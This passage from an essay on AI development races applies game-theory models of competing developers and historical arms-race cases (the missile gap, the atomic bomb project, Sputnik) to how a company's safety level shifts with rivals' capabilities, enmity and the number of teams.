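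Correcting an overestimate looks more promising. If A wrongly believes that B's capability is 1.1 and that B knows A's capability, A will cut its safety to 0.1. If A then learns that B's capability is only 0.1, it can return to full safety. The July 2026 estimates of China's progress could have led an American company into the same mistake.

Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the American overestimate of Soviet missiles in the late 1950s as an example. Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the Americans responded by building quickly. When they learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviets had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing what it had.

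But the United States did not stop when it learned the truth, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000 of these missiles. The atomic bomb project had a similar history. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail to build a bomb, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who noted that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. These cases are stronger evidence that overestimating a rival speeds up a race than that correcting the estimate slows it down. By the time the correction comes, a programme may have budgets, supporters and new purposes that don't depend on the original fear.

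Public evidence of a rival's strength can cause a rush. President Eisenhower made speed a priority for the American satellite programme only after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. An American test failed that December, and the United States put its first satellite into orbit in January 1958. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without prompting its rivals to build their own. That fits the theory that hiding a narrow gap can prevent a race, but secrecy also gave other countries less chance to object, because they didn't know the programme's scale.

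### If there is more than one winner, prize or rival

In *Racing to the Precipice* and the basic version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In practice a company can do harm without winning, as the 2026 test intrusions showed, so a prober that finds its rival far behind may still have to worry about the rival's accidents. Emery-Xu and colleagues also studied races in which the loser's safety matters. They found that states take less care in these races, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets less of the benefit. Suppose that enmity is 1, that neither state knows any capabilities, and that each would have chosen a safety level of 0.8 if only the winner's safety mattered. If the loser's safety matters just as much, each chooses 0.4.

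Coming second may also be better than the models imply. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a follower might benefit from the leader's work, and Chinese developers already use distillation to narrow America's lead. A company that can copy a breakthrough cheaply within months has less reason to gamble on making it first. If it finds that a rival is ahead, it may prefer to wait and learn from that rival.

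A probe can also change what rivals think the prize is worth. If B responds to A's small launch by rushing out its best model, A might conclude that B expects a breakthrough. In the RAND example with a catastrophe cost of 4, A might then value coming first at 30 instead of 10. This would raise the gain from accelerating alone from 1.6 to 5.6, which is more than the catastrophe cost. If both sides thought this way, the coordination game would become a prisoner's dilemma, even if B had only been protecting its customers. An accident could have the opposite effect. Abraham and colleagues suggest that a public backlash might slow development and reduce the advantage of being first.

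A company's stake in its rival, such as Google's in Anthropic, corresponds to lower enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In the example with a gap of 0.1, halving enmity doubles the leader's safety from 0.1 to 0.2, which still leaves an 80% chance of disaster.

Most of these models have only two players. *Racing to the Precipice* allows more, and when capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on the gap between the top two teams. That gap tends to be smaller when there are more teams. If enmity is 1 and the maximum capability is 2, going from two teams to five reduces the average gap from 0.67 to 0.33 and raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%. A company that finds one rival far behind can therefore relax only if the others are far behind as well. It might have to probe them too to find out, and each visible probe could show another rival how close the race is.
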